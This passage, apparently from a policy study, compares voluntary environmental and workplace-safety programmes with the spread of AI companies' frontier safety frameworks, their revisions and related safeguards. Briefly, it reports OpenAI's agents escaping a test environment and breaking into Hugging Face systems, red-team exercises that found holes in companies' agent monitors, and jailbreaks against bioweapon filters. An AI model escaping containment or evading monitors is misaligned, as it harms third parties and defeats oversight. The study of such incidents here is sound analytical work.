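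To find out what did set members apart, Coglianese and Nash matched five member plants with five that had never applied, choosing pairs in the same industry with similar workforces and legal records, and interviewed their environmental managers. Both groups described similar pressure from customers, neighbours and regulators. But managers at member plants said their bosses strongly supported joining and the company thought of itself as green, while managers at the other plants said their bosses would care little about recognition from the agency.

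A survey gave similar results. Plants that had applied to Performance Track rated the importance of being recognised as a top performer at 4.19 on average, against 3.58 among other plants, but the two groups cared equally about avoiding inspections. About 75 per cent of applicants belonged to another voluntary programme, compared with 31 per cent of the rest. The results cover only about 680 of the 3,947 plants surveyed, and the plants reported on themselves. Still, together with the interviews, they support Coglianese and Nash's view that the programme attracted "extroverts", which enjoy dealing with officials and the public but are not necessarily better at protecting the environment.

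Performance Track also offers some evidence that outside checks help. When officials visited 24 members in 2003, they found that 15 had substandard management systems, which the application forms had seldom revealed. The EPA then required applicants to get third-party certification of their systems, and after that such problems became less common. This was progress on a risk management practice, but it doesn't show that the certified plants polluted less.

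The EPA closed Performance Track in May 2009. Environmental groups had objected for years that it gave lighter oversight to firms that had not earned it. In December 2008 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran a front-page investigation in which Lisa Jackson, soon to become head of the EPA, called the programme one of several "window-dressing programs". When she ended it, she said that it belonged to a different era and that members of Congress and others had asked her to halt it. Some officials also thought that regulation was a better use of the staff.

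Even a better selection process would have left the programme small. It had 547 members when it closed, fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 700,000 American facilities that needed environmental permits. Coglianese and Nash argue that this was almost inevitable. If an agency offers valuable rewards, critics ask whether the winners deserve them, so the agency tightens its entry rules and fewer firms apply. They call this the participation paradox, and the EPA's other voluntary programmes fit it:

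| EPA programme | What joining took | What members received | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| SunWise | A short form | Information on protection from the sun | About 13,000 |
| 33/50 | A letter promising to release less of certain toxic chemicals | A certificate | Nearly 1,300 |
| Performance Track | A 29-page form, a management system and yearly reports | Publicity and slightly lighter oversight | 547 |
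| Project XL | A negotiated agreement with officials and community groups | Waivers from environmental rules | About 50 |
| Sustainable Futures | Days of training and changes to product development | Faster review of new chemicals | 8 |

The pattern makes the paradox look slightly stronger than it is, because far more organisations could use a leaflet about sunburn than could design a new chemical. But the effort of joining clearly deterred firms. Intel's agreement under Project XL took 100 meetings of four to six hours each. A scheme this selective can change an industry only if firms outside it copy its members, and the EPA could not show that other firms could learn much from its members. State governments did copy the scheme. More than 20 states ran very similar programmes, although a few of these predated the EPA's, and at least 15 were still running in 2014.

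In the survey, plants that had not applied to Performance Track rated government agencies as a stronger influence on their environmental management than applicants did (4.40 against 4.20). This suggests that penalties may influence firms that ignore a regulator's praise.

### Press releases about violators

In May 2009, the month the EPA ended Performance Track, OSHA expanded a policy of publicising bad employers. Its ten regional offices had previously decided for themselves when to issue a press release about a violator, and some rarely did. Headquarters now told seven regions to issue one whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, while the other three used $45,000. Each release described the violations and the fines, and went to local newspapers and the industry's trade press. After OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 that spring, the local paper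 ran the story on the day of the press release.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the $40,000 cutoff to measure how this publicity affected other employers. A plant fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the plant with the larger fine. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so companies had no reason to bargain for a fine just below it. If compliance in the surrounding area improves abruptly once a plant's fine passes $40,000, publicity is the most likely cause. This design, called regression discontinuity, comes close to a randomised trial for plants near the cutoff. It gives stronger evidence than comparing firms that joined a club with firms that did not.

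Johnson (2017), a draft paper, reports that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at other facilities in the same sector within five kilometres, a fall of 73 per cent. It also reports fewer inspections prompted by a death or another very serious accident, which suggests that employers did more than correct their paperwork. By comparison, earlier research found that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected facility by 28 to 48 per cent.

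The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. This figure is less certain than the 73 per cent, because it depends on how many facilities the news reaches and how quickly the effect fades with distance. The draft conservatively estimated 40 or more, which would still be a large effect for one press release. In later slides, Johnson (2022) reported that compliance improved at facilities up to 50 kilometres away, by about 75 per cent as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. At that rate, matching 210 inspections would take about 280 facilities, a plausible number for a busy industrial area.

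Johnson found substantial improvements where unions were strong, including at plants without a union, and none where unions were weak. This is most likely because workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby ask for better conditions at their own, and employers take them seriously when workers have some bargaining power. The effects were also larger in areas with strong local newspapers. The evidence for change at the named plant itself is weaker. In an early version of the paper, Johnson (2014), most estimates of that plant's later compliance were statistically insignificant, probably because the sample was small.

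### Why a penalty travels further than praise

The adoption rule helps explain the difference. Suppose a safety routine costs a plant $20,000 a year and saves it $8,000 in accident losses. The manager thinks the chance of an inspection in any year is 1 per cent, and that an inspector would fine the plant $50,000 for lacking the routine. Avoiding that fine is worth $500 a year, so s is $500. That is less than the routine's net cost of $12,000, so the plant does without it.

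Then a newspaper reports OSHA's case against a plant down the road. The manager now puts the chance of an inspection at 3 per cent, and realises that a similar story would cost the plant $500,000 in resignations, higher wages and lost customers. The expected penalty becomes 3 per cent of $550,000, or $16,500. With the $8,000, this exceeds the cost of the routine, so the plant adopts it even though OSHA has not changed the fine or visited.

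A plant manager has much less reason to act when a neighbouring plant wins an award than when it is penalised. A plant that copies one of the winner's routines without entering the competition gets none of the reward. Winning requires meeting the whole standard, so a plant far below it gains nothing from getting halfway there. The threat of a penalty gives the same plant a reason to fix each fault, because each fix reduces the likely fine and the chance of bad publicity.

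Praise may still keep enthusiastic firms working ahead of the rules, and so show regulators and other firms that a practice is affordable.

### Where shaming stops working

Public shaming cannot replace inspectors. OSHA has something to publicise only after an inspector has found serious violations, and the news worries other managers only if they think they could be next. Press releases extend the effect of OSHA's few inspections to other firms, but the threat would soon fade if the inspections stopped. The effect may also shrink as stories about violators become routine. Johnson measured a policy that surprised employers, so the study cannot show how they would respond after many such stories in the same town.

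A regulator that publicises faults may also hear about fewer of them. Airline pilots, for example, reported less when they feared discipline. OSHA's press releases avoid some of this problem because they describe what inspectors found. But many inspections begin with a worker's complaint, and an employer who fears bad publicity has more reason to discourage complaints. The FAA's compromise, which protects the report but not the violation, would reduce this problem. It would not help with faults that only the firm can detect, so a regulator may have to choose between publicising those faults and getting firms to report them.

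The facts also have to be simple enough to publish. A reader can understand that a poultry plant had no guardrails, and the inspector could cite the plant because a standard required them. King and Lenox could compare polluters only because the law made plants report their emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Where no rule sets out what a firm should do about a hazard, an inspector has no violation to cite, and it is hard to tell firms that take many precautions from firms that take none.

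## How safety frameworks spread between AI companies

In 2023 no law specified what an AI company had to do if one of its models could help someone make a biological weapon, so some companies began writing their own rules. That September Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). No government had designated Anthropic as an exemplar, but the company hoped its rivals would copy the document, and 11 other companies have since published similar frameworks.

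### If-then commitments and the race to the top

Anthropic's policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments, in which the company promised to put certain safeguards in place if a model reached a dangerous level of ability, called a capability threshold. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces one of these thresholds in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

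Anthropic tests its models for this ability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it measured, among other things, how much the model helped novices and how well it answered questions from a public biology benchmark. If the company could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, it had to bring in stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. These include filters against misuse and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, so the company would have to wait if the safeguards were not ready. It brought in the Level 3 safeguards in May 2025.

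Companies pay most of the cost of such a promise only when a model gets close to the threshold, so c in the adoption rule starts out as little more than the cost of running some tests and writing the document. The low initial cost probably helped frameworks spread, but it also meant that companies could commit to safeguards without knowing whether they could afford them.

Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped its policy would make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped that publishing the policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies competed to improve their safeguards instead of cutting corners. Similar policies would then become voluntary industry standards or inform new laws. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act.

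A published framework can change a rival's decision by giving the rival a template, which lowers c, and by making it awkward for the rival to have no framework, which raises s. It does not change l, the part of the loss from a catastrophe that the rival itself would bear.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty pledges

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain. Four more have since joined. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

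By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are partial cases because IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

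*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, still found 12 developers with a published framework in September 2026. More than two years after the summit, eight of the 20 signatories had not published the kind of framework they had promised. Some may have unpublished frameworks, since European rules let companies satisfy regulators by sharing them privately, but rivals cannot copy those. Airlines also signed up to safety programmes faster than they set them up, even though a regulator was checking on them.

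### Chinese developers

None of the 12 companies is Chinese, although 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu signed the Seoul pledge. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes other promises that Chinese companies have made. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix the faults they found. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five new companies joined. These promises are useful, but they lack the thresholds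 of an if-then commitment, so a company could run every test without having decided in advance what result would make it hold a model back.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published the closest Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's policy, a framework intended as an exemplar for developers. It has "yellow lines", which call for stronger protection and more oversight, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release. One red line concerns models that make it easier to acquire harmful biological agents. The framework's recommended tests for biological risk include LAB-Bench, a benchmark that Anthropic also uses. The if-then idea has reached China, but companies with commercial products may be less persuaded by an exemplar that has no such product to delay.

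Companies may also run some tests without disclosing them. DeepSeek has reportedly checked its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. Chinese regulation pushes companies towards different tests, because developers must register public-facing models and pass a security assessment that deals mainly with content. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to also require frontier safety frameworks and assessments of catastrophic risk.

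### How much of the spread was imitation

Anthropic says its safety policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. Researchers can't test this claim against a comparison group because every large developer could read the policy, but the order of events and the wording of the documents offer some clues.

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could therefore have taken the idea from METR, from Anthropic or from both. METR also writes example drafts and offers to help companies considering a framework. SaferAI, the research organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' assessment, helped write G42's framework. Such advice is a clear case of the normative pressure DiMaggio and Powell described.

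Companies also copied directly. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, report that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The thresholds for biological weapons, for example, are clearly similar. OpenAI's threshold covers a model that helps "novice" actors with a basic technical background, and one of Microsoft's covers help to a person with a science or engineering education. Shared advisers would also produce some of this similarity.

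The Seoul summit probably accounts for more of the adopters. Only three of the 12 frameworks existed when the companies signed the pledge there. Of the 17 signatories that did not yet have a framework, nine later published one, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, have not. This comparison overstates the pledge's effect, since companies that already intended to write a framework had more reason to sign. But it seems unlikely that all nine would have published one without it. Anthropic's example may have mattered most at this stage, because governments could ask for a kind of document that three leading companies had already written.

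All 12 companies had published their frameworks before California's requirement to do so took effect in January 2026, although some may have anticipated it or the European rules. The effect of the laws is clearer in later compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements, and Anthropic had written a similar document in December 2025. By September 2026, the new laws had not led a thirteenth company to publish a framework.

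### What the companies copied

METR's survey covers the frameworks as they stood in December 2025. It counts how many of the 12 include each of the common parts:

| Part of the framework | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
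| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The parts that every company adopted are the broadest ones. The frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA lack the capability thresholds that an if-then commitment depends on.

Even companies with similar thresholds measure risk against different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, while Google DeepMind considers how much extra harm to expect compared with a world without generative AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* criticises companies for setting thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. The same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's, so similar frameworks may lead to different decisions.

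Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs itself, and the four areas count equally. A definite commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best version of every practice in the 12 frameworks would score 54 per cent.

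No company scored more than 50 per cent in any of the four areas. In a race to the top, companies should be adopting each other's best practices, and a framework that combined many of them should score well above the rest. Anthropic's most distinctive arrangements had not spread far either. It has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions to train or deploy models, and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that sees the reports behind those decisions. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and ten scored zero for an oversight body beyond the board. But ten companies scored at least 50 per cent for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Writing down a decision procedure is easier than giving someone the authority to say no, as the English intensive care units found when they adopted the infection checklist.

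Good ideas also came from companies that followed Anthropic. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered the leaders in capability. G42, for example, promised yearly external audits, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. An exemplar could learn from these. But a company whose models are further from dangerous capabilities can promise more easily, because it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon.

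The scores come with several cautions. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a high standard and assessed only the frameworks, so a company with strong but unpublished routines would score badly. They checked whether a commitment was present and did not judge its quality. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, came third.

A company can also fail to do what it has promised. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that reports test results, although it had promised to share such results. Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds for cyberattack ability that xAI had put in a draft of its framework and then dropped from the final version. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) object that AI companies define, carry out and enforce their safety policies themselves. They compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX, for which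 the aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification.

### How companies revised their promises

An exemplar can set a standard only if outsiders can tell when its framework changes. Zhu collected every public version of the 12 companies' frameworks that could be found and compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven companies. The study covers 710 commitments, including new ones. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, when a commitment applied, how strongly it bound the company or what would happen if a test went badly.

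The earlier versions in these pairs contained 536 commitments, to which companies made 306 material changes. In 230 of those changes (75 per cent), they weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Most of the remaining changes strengthened a commitment. OpenAI's April 2025 revision was among the most lopsided, weakening or removing 30 commitments and strengthening two. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company referred to "stronger requirements" for reducing risk.

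The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. Counting every addition as a strengthening lowers the weakened share of all material changes to 48 per cent. That is generous to the companies, since a new promise to publish a report may not make up for a dropped promise to stop. Neither figure measures how much the changes improved or reduced safety.

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn what had changed from a company's own account of a revision. Eight of the 12 revisions came with such an account; xAI published none for its four. For 64 per cent of the material changes in those eight revisions, a reader would not learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of these cases, the company mentioned only the general kind of change. For instance, Google DeepMind had given doubling the pace of AI research as an example of what would cross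 its threshold for AI that speeds up such research. It removed the figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Companies did not identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened their safety frameworks, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened them. If busy staff were just forgetting to list changes, we would expect them to forget both kinds about equally. Zhu therefore thinks Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling fits better, because a company that is keeping up appearances would say less about what it loosens. But Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to hide anything, and the people who write the announcements may just be proud of what they have added.

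The study's main weakness is that Zhu designed it and settled the disputed cases alone, with no second human coder. A version of Claude did the first round of coding, and other Claude models checked a sample. Claude is made by one of the companies under study, although the models were following Zhu's written rules. Agreement was good on which changes were material and in which direction they went. On whether a company had announced a change, it was below the level at which researchers usually draw even tentative conclusions. The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore more reliable than the 64 per cent figure on announcements. Zhu counted changes that went both ways as weakenings, but weakenings still make up 70 per cent when those changes are left out. The study does not compare the frameworks with other industries' voluntary standards, which may weaken in much the same way.

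### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy, which separated the commitments it would keep whatever its rivals did from its recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards as commitments. But it moved its most demanding security standard, which would protect model weights against theft by governments, into the recommendations, and it removed language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low.

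In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that posed significant extra risk. It also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it called public targets rather than hard commitments, and to grade its own progress toward them.

Anthropic gave its old policy a mixed review. The threshold for chemical and biological weapons had pushed it to develop better safeguards at a reasonable cost, and rivals and lawmakers had adopted similar ideas. But thresholds had proved much vaguer than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Yet even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and newer models had appeared by the time such a trial ended. Evidence this uncertain was unlikely to persuade governments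 or rivals to act. The company also thought it could not reach some of the higher safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that called the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Suppose that five companies each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 5 per cent. If one stops and the risk at the others stays the same, the total falls to about 4 per cent. The pause makes things worse only if it raises the average risk at the other four above 1.25 per cent, perhaps because they miss out on the first company's safety research. It is very hard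 to measure how much a careful company's presence reduces its rivals' risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They thought it better for a company to be honest about what it would do than to leave in place a promise it would break. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had an escape clause that let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They also accepted that a promise to pause gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But they worried that Anthropic would be assessing itself, and that some people had lost trust in its promises because the pause had sounded binding.

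They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. Any companies that had copied Anthropic's promises might copy its retreat too. But Version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could match it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

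### Whether rivals followed the retreat

Companies were already adding clauses that let them relax their rules if a rival had done so, and each such clause makes it easier for other companies to escape their own promises. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and its second version, in October 2024, allowed it more widely. In April 2025, ten months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's reading of that revision, praised its clearer structure but judged it a weak commitment.

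Zhu's figures allow a rough check on what happened next. Five companies besides Anthropic had revisions in 2026 that the study covers:

| Company | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Together, these companies weakened 61 existing commitments and strengthened 41, so 60 per cent of the changes were weakenings. The share was 75 per cent in revisions before 2026 by companies other than Anthropic. This drop is evidence against a general retreat, though xAI clearly retreated in its June 2026 revision. The test is crude because some of the revisions may have come before Anthropic's announcement, and counting every commitment equally could miss a single change as important as dropping a pause.

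OpenAI has since paused some training. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early tests then suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

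This looks like an if-then commitment at work, since OpenAI had written the threshold down before it had a model that might cross it. But the accident probably mattered at least as much as the document. The nuclear industry also set up its inspection body only after the Three Mile Island accident.

Anthropic has adjusted its policy several times without restoring the old promise. In April 2026 it added that it might consider pausing in more circumstances than the policy lists, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. In July it narrowed access to the unredacted reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. The same update reworked the threshold for automated AI research, which the company admitted had been hard to define. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. In October, Anthropic's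 *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the company had completed one goal ahead of schedule by building an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The company judged the result itself, after comparing the system with what outside researchers had found through its reward scheme.

Williams and Freund had argued that a company that blames a lack of collective action should push harder for regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic called for governments to have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for slower development. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement between the big AI companies, but noted that other forces were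 still pushing for speed.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. They voluntarily agreed to internal controls, audits and regular meetings on safety standards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses the accord with a mathematical model of companies racing for a prize. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, and a voluntary promise to go slower would not hold either. If audits made safety research more productive, companies would race faster as the risk fell, losing 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gained. These results depend on the model's assumptions about what the companies want, but they fit the record of the frameworks, where companies have found it easier to copy tests and reports than to promise to stop.

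The latest exchange suggests that the leading companies still watch each other closely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic would take voluntarily. According to the Chinese technology outlet InfoQ (2026), Anthropic delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI published its own proposals for the industry within hours. Anthropic, the original exemplar, also acknowledged that OpenAI, a follower, had begun assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment that summer.

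Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a 14-day wait.

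## Which AI safety practices have been copied, and which the law now requires

Four practices are better evidence than the published frameworks of how AI companies run their models: filters that block help with biological weapons, published reports on a model's risks, review by outside evaluators, and tests that companies run on each other's models.

### Filters against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block content that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company trained the classifiers on synthetic examples, and that they only moderately increased the computing needed to run the model. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably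 get past the safeguards and let a user extract a long chain of instructions. Requests for a single fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin, are outside their intended scope.

Anthropic switched on these filters for Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. It hoped its detailed report would help other companies build similar protections.

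OpenAI took much the same step two months later. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated its new product as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards, although the company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. That November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report* that Google DeepMind had taken a similar step. All three companies acted because their tests could not rule out misuse for biological weapons.

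Meta followed in April 2026 with its Muse Spark model. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, Meta judged the model's chemical and biological risk to be high without safeguards and moderate or lower with them. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes Meta's claim that the model refused 98 per cent of requests about bioweapons.

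OpenAI already had its own filter before Anthropic released Opus 4, so this sequence may not show imitation. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes a monitor that detected prompts about dangerous materials and instructed the o3 and o4-mini models to withhold advice. OpenAI (2025) published the system card for those models on 16 April, a month before the Opus 4 release. The leading models also reached a worrying level of biological knowledge within months of each other, so each company would have needed stronger safeguards under its own framework at about the same time. In the notation of the hospital studies, this means that T, the improvement that would have happened anyway, is large. Anthropic claims only that some companies' classifiers are "in a similar vein" to its own.

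The filters also vary in quality. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which includes a proposed minimum standard from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests in which some companies' defences held up while others were broken quickly and cheaply. Someone refused by one model can therefore try another. Suppose there are five equally capable models on the market, and breaking the filters costs $50,000 for four of them and $500 for the fifth. An attacker who knows this will spend $500, so the four stronger filters add little protection until the fifth company has a good one too. By contrast, a factory that installs a guard on a press protects its own workers whatever other factories do.

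Companies that release open-weight models cannot copy the practice, because the classifier runs on the developer's computers and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the classifier. Bengio and colleagues put these models less than a year behind the best closed ones. They also report that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse techniques meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Removing harmful material from the training data beforehand seems harder to undo, so developers of open models would need a different exemplar.

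Outsiders can test a filter by trying to beat it, but they cannot see how a company guards its model weights. Anthropic says it uses more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them would take almost 12 days, which would leave time to notice a theft. A rival could copy this control from Anthropic's description, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary by a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety claims, calls any claim to meet OpenAI's own security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

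### Reports on a model's risks

System cards grew out of model cards, a shorter format that researchers proposed in 2019 for reporting a model's tests. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now publish similar documents. Most of these companies started publishing them before any law required it.

Companies differ widely in the safety tests they report. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of nine companies' flagship models, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all described testing whether their models could help with biological weapons, hack, or automate AI research. xAI covered biology and hacking but not AI research. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral published no tests for any of the three. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported its model's score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but presented it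 as evidence of ability and did not assess the risk, so a company can evidently copy a test without adopting its safety purpose.

Some companies have dropped the most demanding test, the human uplift trial, in which researchers compare how well people do a weapon-related task with and without the model's help. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since it released GPT-5. None of the nine companies reported one for the flagship model that the index assessed. One reason may be that the trials are slow, as Anthropic has complained.

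Anthropic's Risk Reports go further than a system card by explaining how its models' abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards fit together. They build on a May 2025 report about its classifiers, which the company had found useful for both its staff and the public. Google DeepMind and Meta have published long risk reports on single models, but so far only Anthropic seems to publish regular reports covering its whole range of models.

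### Outside evaluators

In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested early versions of both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, so neither company clearly copied the other. By June 2026 the practice had spread to some rivals, as the index's evidence on testing before release shows:

| Company and model | Outside testers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, and the US and UK government institutes |
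| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, according to the company |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | No public mention |

Apollo Research worked for three of these companies, and SecureBio and Irregular for two each. Shared evaluators can carry methods from one company to the next, much as the nuclear industry's inspectors do. METR is a likely example. In March 2026 it published the results of a staff member's three-week attempt to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, run with a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research. Both exercises found new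 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's example may have encouraged OpenAI to take part, but so may the escape of OpenAI's own agents that July.

METR has also reviewed companies' reasoning about their own tests. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, and a summary of its advice to OpenAI on testing an open-weight model. It has since reviewed parts of several more Anthropic risk reports. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no independent review of the safety tests for any of the nine flagship models, and a member of its panel criticised Anthropic for having no independent audit. Both can be true because reviewing a company's written argument is easier than checking its data and rerunning its tests. Stelling and colleagues scored Amazon's framework zero on having outsiders repeat its tests of safeguards.

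The evaluators' independence is also limited. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some of them, although OpenAI never makes payment depend on the result. METR and the two government institutes have no financial ties to OpenAI beyond free use of its models. Anthropic can review and possibly redact what evaluators publish. The longest continuous access that OpenAI or Google DeepMind gave any outside tester before release was between two and three weeks.

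Companies do have a legitimate reason to limit evaluators' access. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to several companies' unreleased models would be an attractive target. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) aims to make outside assessment more rigorous. The paper lists 28 affiliations, a sign that many people are thinking about how to audit these companies.

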